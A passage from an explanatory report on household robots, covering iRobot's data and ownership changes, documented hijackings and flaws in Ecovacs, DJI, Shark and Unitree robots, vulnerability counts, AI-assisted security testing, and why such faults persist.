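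That September, Angle told IEEE Spectrum he had meant that a Roomba could share its map with other devices in the home if the owner allowed it. To follow a command like "turn on the lights in the kitchen", he said, the devices have to know which room is the kitchen and which lights are in it, and a Roomba already makes the necessary map. He added that a map left the robot only if the owner asked to see it in the app. The magazine wrote that iRobot probably hadn't deserved the uproar.

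iRobot's promise was better than what some rivals offered at the time or later. Mozilla's *Ecovacs Deebot* (2021) found that Ecovacs could share customers' personal information for marketing, and could sell it unless they opted out. But a promise not to sell data still leaves a company free to share it with permission, to use it for its own purposes, and to be bought along with it.

On 4 August 2022, Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion. Silicon UK's *Amazon’s $1.7bn iRobot Acquisition Cleared By UK’s CMA* (2023) reports that a group of 20 campaign organisations asked US regulators to stop the deal and warned that Amazon might sell Roombas at or near a loss to get more personal data. SOMO's *Civil Society Groups Submission to the EC on Amazon iRobot* (2023), written with three other groups, suggested that Amazon might combine iRobot's data with its Alexa speakers.

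Regulators disagreed about how valuable the data were. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared the deal in June 2023. In *Anticipated acquisition by Amazon.com, Inc of iRobot Corporation* (2023), the CMA concluded from internal documents and rivals' evidence that vacuums and their data were not generally an important input for smart-home platforms. It also judged that the personal data Amazon could gain by promoting Roombas at rivals' expense would be of small benefit, because few British homes had a robot vacuum. iRobot earned only about $11 million of its $1.2 billion revenue in the UK in 2022, so the second finding in particular is weak evidence about the United States.

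Three weeks later the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation and took the data more seriously. EUbusiness reproduces its reasoning that Amazon would gain the data iRobot got from users, vacuums and third parties, and might use it to rank products and target advertisements better than other marketplaces could. The formal objections that the European Commission (2023) sent Amazon that November concerned the market for robot vacuums, where Amazon might hamper rival makers who depended on its store.

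Press reports on 18 January 2024 suggested that the Commission would block the purchase, and the companies abandoned it on 29 January. The FTC, which had run its own investigation, welcomed the news. It said it had examined the deal's effects on consumer privacy, among other things, but the "significant concerns" it reported were about competition. Amazon blamed "undue and disproportionate regulatory hurdles" and argued that customers would lose faster innovation and lower prices. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Probes FTC’s Questionable Consultation with Foreign Officials to Block iRobot/Amazon Merger* (2024) then announced an inquiry by the committee's Republican chairman into the FTC's contacts with foreign regulators.

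No regulator decided whether households should object to Amazon having their floor plans. In merger reviews, regulators consider whether data would give a company an advantage over its rivals, and a very private map may be of little use to an online retailer.

### When the company itself is sold

iRobot's market value fell from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million, according to Fortune (2025), although it still had 42% of the US robot vacuum market. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy and announced a sale to Picea, the Chinese company that made most of its vacuums and had lent it money. The objection this time was about a foreign government. The Office of Rep. Ritchie Torres' *Reps. Torres and Nunn Call for National Security Review of iRobot Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a letter from a Democrat and a Republican in Congress, who feared that China could compel Picea to hand over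 interior maps of American homes. They asked for a national security review that might block the sale.

The sale went through on 23 January 2026, and Picea now owns all of iRobot's shares. A share sale leaves the data with the same company, under the same privacy policy, so iRobot could change owners without breaking its 2017 promises. Picea gains influence over what iRobot does next, including its future privacy policy.

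If a bankrupt company sells its assets separately, it can sell the customer database too, and how far the company's old promises bind the buyer depends on the contract, the court and the law. If the company closes, its robots may lose their app and cloud connection. Fortune described this as the worst case for Roomba owners, whose vacuums would still clean. A closure would not by itself determine who keeps the maps on the servers.

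iRobot (2026) announced safeguards along with the sale. A new US subsidiary, iRobot Safe, is to be responsible for American customers' data, with a board of US citizens and an independent data security officer. The company's chief executive, Gary Cohen, had already given an assurance about where customer data would stay, as TechRadar's *The iRobot takeover is complete* reports. iRobot also presents iRobot Safe to its European customers as part of its data protection, although the subsidiary's stated responsibility is for American data and "other iRobot controls" are meant to help cover the rest.

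This is more than many companies offer when they change owners, and an independent board could refuse a request from Picea. But iRobot Safe is a subsidiary of a company that Picea wholly owns, and when iRobot announced it, iRobot did not explain who appoints the directors or whether the owner can change the rules later. Picea also makes the robots, so keeping the stored data separate doesn't fully resolve concerns about the devices that will collect more, though iRobot has kept its engineering in Massachusetts. iRobot made its promises in January 2026, when the board and officer were still plans, so the promises don't show how the arrangement was working by the end of the year.

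## How have outsiders taken control of robots in homes?

In May 2024, strangers took control of at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in American homes within about a week. Remote takeovers like these involve controlling a robot's movement, sensors or speech without the owner's permission. Most other public evidence of remote takeover comes from researchers, who found ways into robots made by Ecovacs, DJI, Shark and Unitree but did no harm.

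### Slurs in Minnesota, a dog in Los Angeles

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his Ecovacs robot vacuum make a noise like a broken-up radio signal, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. The app showed that a stranger was using the robot's camera feed and remote control. Swenson changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon moved again, and a voice shouted racial slurs through its speaker in front of his wife and teenage son.

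Swenson switched the robot off and put it in the garage. On the same day, someone made an X2 in Los Angeles chase a dog around the house and shout abuse. Five days later, a third X2 shouted slurs at its owners in El Paso, Texas, until they unplugged it. The Australian broadcaster ABC made the attacks public that October. The total number of attacks is unknown, according to Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets*.

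Swenson suspected that the intruder was a teenager jumping from device to device. The slurs had alerted the family to the intrusion, and he was more disturbed by what a quieter intruder could have seen. The family had kept the robot on the same floor as the main bedroom, where his youngest children took showers.

### Reused passwords and older flaws

Ecovacs attributed the break-ins to credential stuffing, the technique that had let intruders into Ring cameras, tech360.tv reports. The company had seen about 90 times the usual number of login attempts, all from one device in an unusual location, and had blocked its address. Ecovacs found no evidence that anyone had obtained usernames and passwords by breaching its own systems. That finding doesn't rule out an intruder using a password stolen elsewhere, though Global News took it to mean that nobody had hacked any owner's account.

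The X2 required a four-digit PIN as well as a password for video and remote control. Researchers had shown at a hacking conference in 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN, not the server or the robot, so someone with a stolen password could bypass the PIN by avoiding the official app.

The two explanations are compatible, since reused passwords would explain how the intruders got into the accounts, and the PIN flaw how they then gained access to the camera and wheels. This is an inference from public reports, and examining the three robots might disprove it.

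Neither explanation accounts for why Swenson's new password didn't keep the intruder out. The intruder's existing login may have stayed valid. Services usually give a signed-in user a token, a digital pass that saves them from entering the password each time, and a careful service cancels old tokens when the password changes. *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024) reports that researchers found Ecovacs kept tokens on its servers even after customers deleted their accounts. It is only a guess that an old token also stayed valid after Swenson's password changed.

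The researchers, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, had also found a more serious flaw. They told the Def Con hacking conference in August 2024 that someone within 450 feet (about 140 metres) could take over an Ecovacs robot through Bluetooth. The intruder could then keep controlling it over the internet, with access to its camera, microphone, room maps and Wi-Fi password. The vacuums switched Bluetooth on only for short periods, while the lawnmowers left it on all the time.

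A household would have had little chance of noticing an intruder. The Ecovacs robots had no light to show that the camera was on. Some models were supposed to play a warning sound every five minutes during filming, but an intruder could disable it. A compromised robot could also attack other Ecovacs robots nearby.

The Bluetooth flaw probably played no part in the May attacks, because an intruder would have had to be near each house to use it and the victims lived well over a thousand kilometres apart. It would be more useful to a hostile neighbour or a former partner parked outside.

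Giese had reported the Bluetooth flaw to Ecovacs in December 2023, five months before the attacks, according to Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you*. When the researchers went public, a spokesperson said the company would not fix the flaws and that users "do not need to worry excessively about this". Ecovacs reversed that decision within weeks.

Ecovacs's *Bluetooth Remote Code Execution (BLE RCE) Vulnerability in Deebot Product Series* (2024), dated 19 November, announced an update for eight models, including the X2. The company sent it to all users, who then had to complete the installation. The flaw in the PIN check for live video took longer to fix. Ecovacs had already described it as resolved, but people who spoke to the ABC called the first patch insufficient. Ecovacs's *Insufficient PIN Validation for Live Video Feed Access in App* (2024), dated 17 December,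 announced a server change and a new version of the app, which owners had to install themselves.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then confirmed in *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025) that an attacker in Bluetooth range, or with suitable network access, could in some cases take complete control of the robots by combining flaws. CISA warned that its list of affected products was incomplete, and it showed no available fix for one flaw. Its later notice, *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, covers further weaknesses that could let an attacker send the robots malicious updates.

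Reselling a robot creates another risk. Somebody who sold an Ecovacs robot might have been able to spy on the buyer, because tokens remained after an account was deleted. Sellers can be at risk too. The British consumer group Which? found that a factory reset of the Enabot Ebo Air, a small camera robot on wheels, left the seller's Wi-Fi password on the device. Enabot fixed the problems after hearing about them, according to Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*.

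### One owner, 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then built an app that connected to them with his own robot's credentials. The servers treated him as the owner of roughly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries.

Azdoufal could watch through the vacuums' cameras, listen through their microphones and steer them. He could also see floor plans, battery levels, serial numbers and internet addresses, which reveal approximate locations. DroneXL (2026) reports that his program collected over 100,000 messages from the devices in nine minutes. TechSpot gives a more exact figure of about 6,700 vacuums. It also counts several thousand portable power stations that used the same servers, for a total of more than 10,000 devices.

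Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, an American technology news site, whose reporters asked him to find a Romo that a colleague had recently reviewed. Using only its serial number, he found the robot, produced an accurate plan of the colleague's flat and opened a live video feed, according to PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026). Before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that it had fixed the problem.

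DJI's own timeline starts earlier, in late January 2026. According to its *Security and Continuous Improvement*, staff found the fault during a routine internal review, and two independent researchers reported it afterwards. DJI told Popular Science, for *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, that it had sent out two automatic patches, on 8 and 10 February.

DJI was wrong when it told The Verge that the fault was fixed. According to DroneXL, the first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers, so robots connected to the remaining ones were still exposed. DJI may well have been working on the fault before Azdoufal spoke up, but outsiders cannot check when the company found it.

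The two patches left open at least two other flaws that Azdoufal had found. One let owners view their own Romo's camera without entering its security PIN. The Verge considered the other too serious to describe while DJI was still working on it. By March, DJI had fixed the PIN flaw and was promising a broader upgrade within a month, according to DroneXL (2026).

DJI has said that it found no evidence of misuse and that the unusual activity came mainly from researchers' tests. TechSpot describes a letter in which the company attributed the activity to a very small number of users, nearly all of them researchers, which leaves a few users unexplained. How much this should reassure owners depends on how complete DJI's access records are, and the company has published little about them.

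Azdoufal received an email promising him $30,000 for one discovery. According to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), DJI confirmed that it had rewarded a researcher but did not name anyone or specify the flaw. In 2017, DJI had offered the same sum to Kevin Finisterre, an American researcher who found that its staff had accidentally published keys to its cloud storage. Finisterre turned down the offer because of its legal terms, and DJI publicly called him a hacker. DroneXL, which had criticised DJI over that episode, judged that the company had handled Azdoufal's report properly.

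Azdoufal needed some skill to do this, but probably less than he would have a few years earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, argues that AI coding tools make it much easier for people with limited technical knowledge to find and exploit such flaws. Azdoufal is a software engineer, so his case is weak evidence for that claim, though he found the flaw without looking for one.

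### What 674,000 replies from Shark robots mean

The Shark case involved far more robots, but there is much less direct evidence about any one of them. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that a certificate taken from one Shark vacuum, which identifies the device to the server, could give access to others. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that the flaw exposed live camera feeds, stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords in readable form.

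For 24 hours, tokay0 watched one region of Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the connections for Shark's robots. More than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers appeared, and about 674,000 devices replied to a test message. Some headlines described these as millions of vulnerable vacuums, but a reply to the test message does not show that anyone had hacked the home.

A serial number shows only that a device was connected and that the observer could see its traffic. A reply also shows that a message reached the device, but not that anyone opened the camera, read the map or took control. According to Vacuum Wars, the researcher observed the devices communicating and did not test or compromise them individually. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against customers.

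The 674,000 figure is a count of devices that responded to an outsider, roughly 45% of those seen, and no victims have been confirmed. The researcher said it was "difficult to estimate the exact number of affected devices". Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* reports that it was even harder to tell which robots had certificates with excessive permissions. The count covered one region on one day, so it missed robots that were offline or connected elsewhere. The data at risk also varies by device, since a vacuum without a camera has no video to expose.

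SharkNinja, the maker, acknowledged the report in March 2026, according to CyberInsider, and the researcher published it on 13 July while the flaw was still unfixed. Malwarebytes says the first warning came more than six months before publication, but Vacuum Wars also says it came in March. According to Tom's Hardware, the researcher complained that SharkNinja had played down the flaw's severity and had questioned whether it deserved an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The company had posted nothing about the flaw by 16 July.

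SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July, a week after publication. The flaw was in the rules on the company's servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. Before the patch, they could only turn off remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi. If someone copied a home's Wi-Fi password before the patch, that password still works until the owner changes it. No one is known to have done so, but a cautious owner might change the password anyway.

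### Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs

In September 2025, Finisterre, who had refused DJI's money in 2017, and a fellow researcher, Andreas Makris, published a way to take over robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. IEEE Spectrum reported that the method affected the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

These robots use Bluetooth to receive the details of a new Wi-Fi network. The Bluetooth connection relied on a secret that was the same in every robot, so someone who learned it from one could pose as the rightful user of another. The researchers could gain complete control from within Bluetooth range. Makris warned that a compromised robot could look for others nearby and take them over without further human help.

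At GEEKCon, a security contest held in Shanghai that December, the Chinese research group DARKNAVY demonstrated this kind of spread. It took over one Unitree humanoid and used it to reach a second, which had no internet connection. On stage, the organisers let a hijacked robot knock down a mannequin. The test showed that an infection can pass between two nearby robots, but not how far it would spread through a town with few such robots.

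Finisterre and Makris said they contacted Unitree in May 2025 and that the company stopped answering in July. After they published, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them in updates. Each Unitree robot was unprotected until it received its update, whereas Shark customers were protected as soon as Shark changed its servers.

Few ordinary homes have humanoid robots, so the Unitree case is evidence about the kind of robot companies hope to put in homes, not about what has happened there. If a household buys one, neighbours, visitors and people on the street outside would be best placed to exploit a Bluetooth flaw.

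### The check that was missing

| Case | Kind of fault | Reach | Who could use it | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs X2 attacks, 2024 | Reused passwords, by the company's account, and a PIN that only the app checked | At least three homes | Anyone with a working password | Choose a new password; later, update the app |
| Ecovacs Bluetooth flaw, published 2024 | Poorly protected Bluetooth connection | Robots within about 140 metres | Someone nearby | Complete the robot's update |
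| DJI Romo, 2026 | Server did not check whose robot it was | About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries | An ordinary owner with some technical skill | Nothing |
| Shark, 2026 | Server let one robot's certificate reach others | 674,000 devices replied in one region | Someone able to extract a certificate from one robot | Nothing |
| Unitree, 2025 | One secret shared by all robots | Robots in Bluetooth range, with possible spread | Someone nearby | Make sure the robot received its update |

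DJI's and Shark's servers both checked that a message came from a genuine customer or device, but not that the sender had any right to access the robot. Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester at the firm Finite State, called the Shark flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure", and the description also fits DJI's Romo.

Authorisation has to cover both the messages a robot sends and the instructions it receives. A stranger who can receive a robot's messages can see its maps, status and perhaps its video. If they can also send it instructions, they may be able to take control of it by moving it or switching on its microphone. Azdoufal could do both. If a company stops strangers only from receiving messages, they could still move its robots without seeing the maps or video. This is one reason why "fixed" can mean several things in a company's announcement.

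Encryption did not stop Azdoufal. It keeps outsiders from reading messages on their way to the server, but he was a customer with valid credentials, and the server sent him the messages in readable form. DJI pointed out that the connection between the Romo and its servers had always been encrypted, which DroneXL accepted but considered irrelevant. DroneXL had also praised the Romo at its European launch for storing room maps on the device instead of in the cloud, yet Azdoufal could still produce plans of other people's homes. The vacuum had passed three security certifications by the time of the fault.

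The Ecovacs PIN flaw is similar to these two. The server left the app to decide whether to allow video access, and the app runs on a phone that the company does not control. Ecovacs's Bluetooth flaw and the Unitree flaw were instead authentication failures, in which the robot accepted a stranger as a legitimate user.

How far an attack can reach depends largely on whether the fault is in the maker's servers or in the robot's Bluetooth connection. An intruder can use a server fault from any distance, but the maker can fix it for everybody in an afternoon. A Bluetooth fault limits the attacker to one neighbourhood at a time, but the repair has to reach every robot, including those that owners keep offline or have passed on to a relative. A Bluetooth fault may be more dangerous for someone worried about a violent former partner.

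### What control of a moving body adds

An intruder who controls a robot vacuum's wheels can drive it from the kitchen to a bathroom door and wait there, which is why Swenson thought at once of the shower. Closed doors and stairs still confine the robot, and its camera has a poor view from ankle height, but the household no longer decides which rooms the robot enters.

Intruders can also speak through a robot to frighten or deceive people. The Ecovacs intruders used speech crudely. A calmer intruder might do more harm, for instance by asking a child whether anyone else was home, and the child may have no reason to doubt a household robot that talks. Nobody has reported such a case with a robot vacuum, although an intruder did speak to an eight-year-old through her family's Ring camera in 2019.

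In the Los Angeles attack, the hijacker spoke through a robot vacuum and used it to chase a dog. A robot vacuum is slow and light, so most adults can step over it or pick it up. But it can frighten a dog, and a toddler or a person with a walking frame may be unable to get out of its way. Published accounts of the 2024 attacks describe distress but no injuries. The most likely serious harm from a hijacked vacuum is a fall, which so far is plausible but undocumented.

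A hijacked humanoid could hit a person with far more energy than a hijacked vacuum. A 4-kilogram vacuum rolling at 0.3 metres a second carries about 0.2 joules, roughly what a small apple gains in falling 20 centimetres. Unitree's G1 weighs about 35 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops 60 centimetres as it topples over, it releases about 200 joules, a thousand times as much. Only part of that would go into a person underneath, but it could easily injure a small child. An intruder could cause this just by making the robot fall, without controlling its hands well.

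Deliberately harming someone with a robot's hands is harder. Lichtenberg cites Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, who expects today's humanoids to remain too clumsy for the jobs their makers promise. If Brooks is right, an intruder would also struggle to make one use a knife or turn a key. But pushing somebody takes much less dexterity than folding a shirt, and the mannequin in Shanghai was knocked down without any fine finger movements. Robots sold with teleoperation already have controls that let a distant person use their arms, and an authorisation fault could give a stranger those controls, along with whatever skill the robot has.

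Stopping a hijacked humanoid is harder too. Swenson could switch off his vacuum and put it in the garage, and the family in El Paso unplugged theirs. A humanoid's owner would have to walk up to a 35-kilogram machine that someone else is controlling and find the switch.

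## How common are these faults, and why do they last?

The faults at Ecovacs, DJI, Shark and Unitree were discovered one at a time, usually because somebody happened to look closely at that robot. Researchers have now estimated how common such faults are both by counting published flaws and by testing every product in a chosen group. The second method is a much better guide to how likely a shopper is to buy a faulty robot.

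### Counting published flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the Def Con hacking conference, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that, in the group's first analysis, attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably need something in between, such as an account on the machine.

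The group also analysed 255 records of flaws in robots. An attacker could use 167 of these flaws (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing the owner to do anything. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that such attacks are unproven. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.

That comparison probably makes robots look worse than they are. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair in the code, while a robot maker can repair its servers without telling anyone. But even if makers had fixed half of the other 128 flaws without announcing it, only 75% of the robot flaws would be fixed.

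These percentages don't measure the chance that an intruder will attack a particular home. Each record is a flaw, so one that affects hundreds of thousands of vacuums counts the same as one that affects a few hundred lawnmowers. Many robots also work in factories, hospitals and armies rather than homes. The records depend, too, on which robots researchers choose to examine, and they tend to pick ones that are popular, affordable or covered by a reward scheme. A maker that welcomes reports can therefore end up with more records than one that ignores them. Adding 100 minor flaws that require a login would lower the share needing no login from 65.5% to 47% without making any home safer.

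Some flaws never reach the public catalogues. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported 38 flaws in three consumer robots but chose not to request entries in CVE, the standard public list, because they think it does little to get products fixed. Too much worthless material also gets published. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups in the first seven and a half months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and that submissions are usually rejected because they contain no exploit code.

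The security firm VicOne helped to build the robot database, and The Robot Report lists robot makers among VicOne's customers. Researchers from a VicOne lab also organise the robot hacking village, according to the event site CTFtime. VicOne therefore gains when robots look unsafe. Outsiders can check the entries because the database is open, but judgements, such as classing 81 flaws as safety-relevant, deserve more caution than the simple counts.

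### An AI agent and three robots

Alias Robotics, a Spanish security firm, and outside collaborators found the 38 flaws while testing how far an AI agent could speed up this kind of research. They published the test in March 2026. The firm's agent, CAI, uses language models to plan and carry out security tests. It received only the product name of each robot. Human operators guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a maker's servers.

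IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), co-written with someone from a second security firm, reports that CAI and its operators found nine flaws in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps the wearer walk) and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner. Of the 38 flaws, the researchers rated 16 critical, 14 high, six medium and two low. Most of the serious flaws were basic. All three robots left important connections open without authentication. The mowers also all used the same secret, so someone with access to one could reach the 267 connected at the time.

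The work took CAI about seven hours, and the researchers estimated that experts would have needed 33. They put the speedup at three to five times, depending on the robot, but acknowledge that the times "do not represent controlled measurements". They report a time for only one human-led test, in which an independent team took about five hours to get similar results on the exoskeleton. CAI averaged a little over two hours per robot, so the real speedup on that product may have been closer to double. This comparison is rough, because a team working for five hours does more than five hours of labour. Even the 33-hour estimate is far shorter than the "months of specialized security research" in the paper's summary.

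At least three findings are also unconfirmed. The researchers inferred two of the exoskeleton flaws from the app's code without demonstrating them, and they saw one flaw on the window cleaner's cloud platform once but could not reproduce it. Three products are also far too few to represent the market. The researchers claim that anyone with the right AI tools can now find such flaws, but they did not test any beginners. The people operating the tools worked with robot security specialists, who can recognize a promising lead.

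Alias and IOActive both sell security services. Part of the funding came from a European grant for Alias's own robot defence product, and the paper concludes that such defences need to evolve to use generative AI. These interests are a reason to be careful with the speed figures and the proposed remedy. The flaws are easier to believe, since the researchers demonstrated many of them. IOActive also found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots in 2017, and it now lists the same weaknesses as it did then: services without authentication, unencrypted communication, and updates that the robot accepts without checking who made them.

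Making flaws cheaper to find helps whoever looks first. Before launch, a maker can run the same kind of agent with full access to the code, and a few hours of testing cost little compared with designing a robot. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one useful flaw, while the maker has to find nearly all of them. But a maker that finds a flaw first can fix it across the whole fleet.

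Testing first won't help robots that are already in homes and no longer receive updates. Publishing flaws also becomes riskier for owners. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI systems built working attacks from published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. If that holds for robots, many more people could exploit a flaw that is public but not yet fixed, as Shark's briefly was.

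AI tools are also getting better at finding the kind of error behind the DJI and Shark cases, where software does the wrong thing without crashing. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known past errors of this type without hints. They missed the other ten, so a clean result doesn't prove that a robot is safe.

### Testing products chosen in advance

A vulnerability database lists only products in which somebody found a flaw. Testers who choose their products beforehand also record the ones that pass, so they can calculate a failure rate.

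The most useful test of this kind for robot vacuums comes from South Korea, where the internet security and consumer agencies published checks of six models on 2 September 2025. They used 40 criteria covering the app, the maker's policies and the device. Three of the six, made by Narwal, Dreame and Ecovacs, did too little to confirm who the user was, according to Asia Business Daily's *Security Vulnerabilities Found in Cameras of Chinese Robot Vacuums*. The flaws exposed photographs of homes and let outsiders switch on cameras. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums* adds that strangers could watch the Dreame X50 Ultra's camera live and open its photo gallery.

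The agencies thought abuse was unlikely in normal use, though possible for a skilled attacker. Samsung and LG did best overall, but the agencies found the settings of the firmware (the robot's built-in software) generally weak on all six models.

*Is your robovac camera spying?*, an article on the Australian technology site CyberShack, dismissed the coverage as a "media beat-up" to promote Korean brands. Korean agencies gave Korean companies the top marks, so scepticism about the ranking is reasonable. The possible bias is a weaker reason to doubt the flaws, because the makers accepted instructions to fix them and have since done so.

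Three of the six models had serious faults, but the sample is too small to show how common such faults are across the market. Even if the agencies had picked the models at random, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The findings do show that serious faults are not confined to obscure brands.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Top tier’ security?* (2025) reports that the Chinese brands behind several of the flawed models claimed to comply with EN 303 645, a European security standard for connected consumer devices. An official at a certification body said that the products met basic European requirements but that the Korean test was stricter.

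Consumer Reports, an American testing organisation, scores robot vacuums on more than 70 indicators, such as whether a company encrypts data and what its privacy policy discloses. Its older comparison, *Is Your Robotic Vacuum Sharing Data About You?*, found no serious flaws and rated Ecovacs and Shark "Very Good" for data security, although neither company had a programme for researchers to report flaws. Both companies' robots later turned out to have serious flaws. A checklist can confirm that a vacuum encrypts its messages, but testers may have to try reaching another customer's robot to discover that the server doesn't check ownership.

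Even basic faults have lasted. In January 2019, the German laboratory AV-TEST published *Robot vacuums undergo a security check*, a test of four expensive models. It gave iRobot and Vorwerk three stars out of three and Dyson two, but could not recommend the Roborock S55, which sent some data unencrypted. Euroconsumers (2026) tested 13 smart-home devices, including Eufy and Dreame vacuums, and found robot vacuum apps that sent email addresses and passwords unencrypted to the cloud. The two tests show that some makers still omit a protection that others had in 2019, but not that the same fault survived, because they covered different products.

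### Who pays for a repair

Security work costs about the same whether a maker sells a hundred robots or a million. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, that adds 15 cents to each of a million vacuums, but $1,500 to each humanoid in a batch of 100, the size planned for the $1,688 Nori A3. Small makers therefore have a strong incentive to skip the engineer. Large makers may not have much to spare either, as iRobot's bankruptcy suggests. But thin margins can't be the whole explanation. Ecovacs, one of the five largest vacuum makers, at first said it would not fix its Bluetooth flaw.

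These faults also last because buyers can't see how secure a robot is. The box lists suction power and battery life, but even a careful shopper can't tell that the maker's server lacks a security check. If two vacuums look equally safe, buyers choose the cheaper one, and the maker that paid for testing loses the sale. When something goes wrong, most of the harm falls on the household and on guests and cleaners who never chose the product.

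Some evidence suggests that buyers hardly react even when they are told about these faults. Asia Business Daily's *Roborock's Throne Shaken* reported in October 2025 that Samsung and LG had failed to gain market share overall after the Korean findings. Samsung's share of the mid-priced segment did rise, from somewhere in the teens to the mid-30s percent, while LG lost share. One month is too short to judge, and customers may have moved from one Chinese brand to another. Even so, Samsung and LG were using security to try to win customers from Chinese rivals in 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung and LG bet on security features to wrest robot vacuum market*.

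Many makers also rent their cloud service or app platform from another company. A maker can't repair that service or platform itself, and a flaw in it can affect otherwise unrelated brands. The window cleaner's unconfirmed flaw was of this type. While testing the robot's connection to Gizwits, a platform that serves many companies, the researchers briefly received technical details of another firm's air conditioner. AV-TEST had raised a similar concern about Xiaomi, whose single app controlled the Roborock vacuum along with cameras and smoke detectors. However, one repair by the supplier can protect every brand at once.

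When a maker ends support for a model, any fault in the robot itself becomes permanent, although the robot may keep working for years. Shoppers rarely learn when support will end. For the FTC's *Smart Device Makers’ Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting*, staff looked up 184 connected products, from phones to home appliances, and found that nearly 89% of the makers' web pages did not disclose how long updates would last. A company that promises five years of updates gains little over competitors that promise none if customers don't notice the difference.

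Researchers' reports of security flaws may never reach anyone at the company. In Copper Horse's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026), only 199 of 491 makers of connected consumer devices (40.5%) had a public way to report a flaw. The share was 46.5% in Europe but 34.5% in Asia, where most robot vacuums come from. IoT Insider reports a prediction that, without regulation, it could take until around 2040 for every maker to have a public reporting channel.

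Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) gives a much better result, with only 10 of 75 smart-home makers lacking a security contact. This is probably because Consumer Reports surveyed a much shorter list of smart-home companies and had already surveyed them a year earlier, which may have encouraged the 11 that added a contact in the meantime.

A contact address also doesn't guarantee an answer. Of the six companies IOActive contacted in 2017, four responded. Two of them promised fixes that never came, and one flaw took more than a year to patch. In 2026 Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker, told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". Researchers can set deadlines, as Alias Robotics did with a 90-day limit for the flaws in its own earlier database, described in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability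 Database*. A deadline puts pressure on the company, but if it passes without a fix, the robots' owners carry the risk.

### Makers that fixed quickly

Other makers, such as DJI and Shark, fixed their server faults quickly, although DJI's first patches were incomplete. The Korean agencies' findings led every affected maker to make corrections, and all six companies submitted improvement plans.

Unitree's handling of security reports changed most visibly. The company had stopped answering researchers in 2025. But when Olivier Laflamme, who also worked on the Alias study, reported a new way to take over its G1 humanoid, Unitree fixed its cloud service before he published his findings in August 2026. It released an update for the robots days later and paid him $6,700 in rewards. Laflamme praised the response, though he had not checked the update. The new flaw again let someone within Bluetooth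 range take full control of the robot, so Unitree had become better at answering reports but had not yet prevented this kind of fault.

Most of these quick repairs followed publicity or an official test. Shark had known of its flaw for about four months but fixed it within a week of publication, so the delay probably had more to do with priority than with the difficulty of the work. Publicity did not always work, however. When IOActive described Hypershell's refusal in April 2026, the month after the study, it reported no change in the company's position.

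## How do robot models learn from homes, and who sees the recordings?

Repairing a server keeps strangers out of a robot but doesn't limit what the maker collects. Makers of household robots want recordings from inside homes to train their robots. Some of those recordings come from live sessions in which an employee looks around the room through the robot's cameras.

### Why a model needs examples from homes

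A robot vacuum can follow rules that programmers write, such as turning when its bumper touches something. Nobody has managed to write rules for folding whatever shirt comes out of a laundry basket, so makers train a VLA on recorded examples, which engineers call imitation learning.

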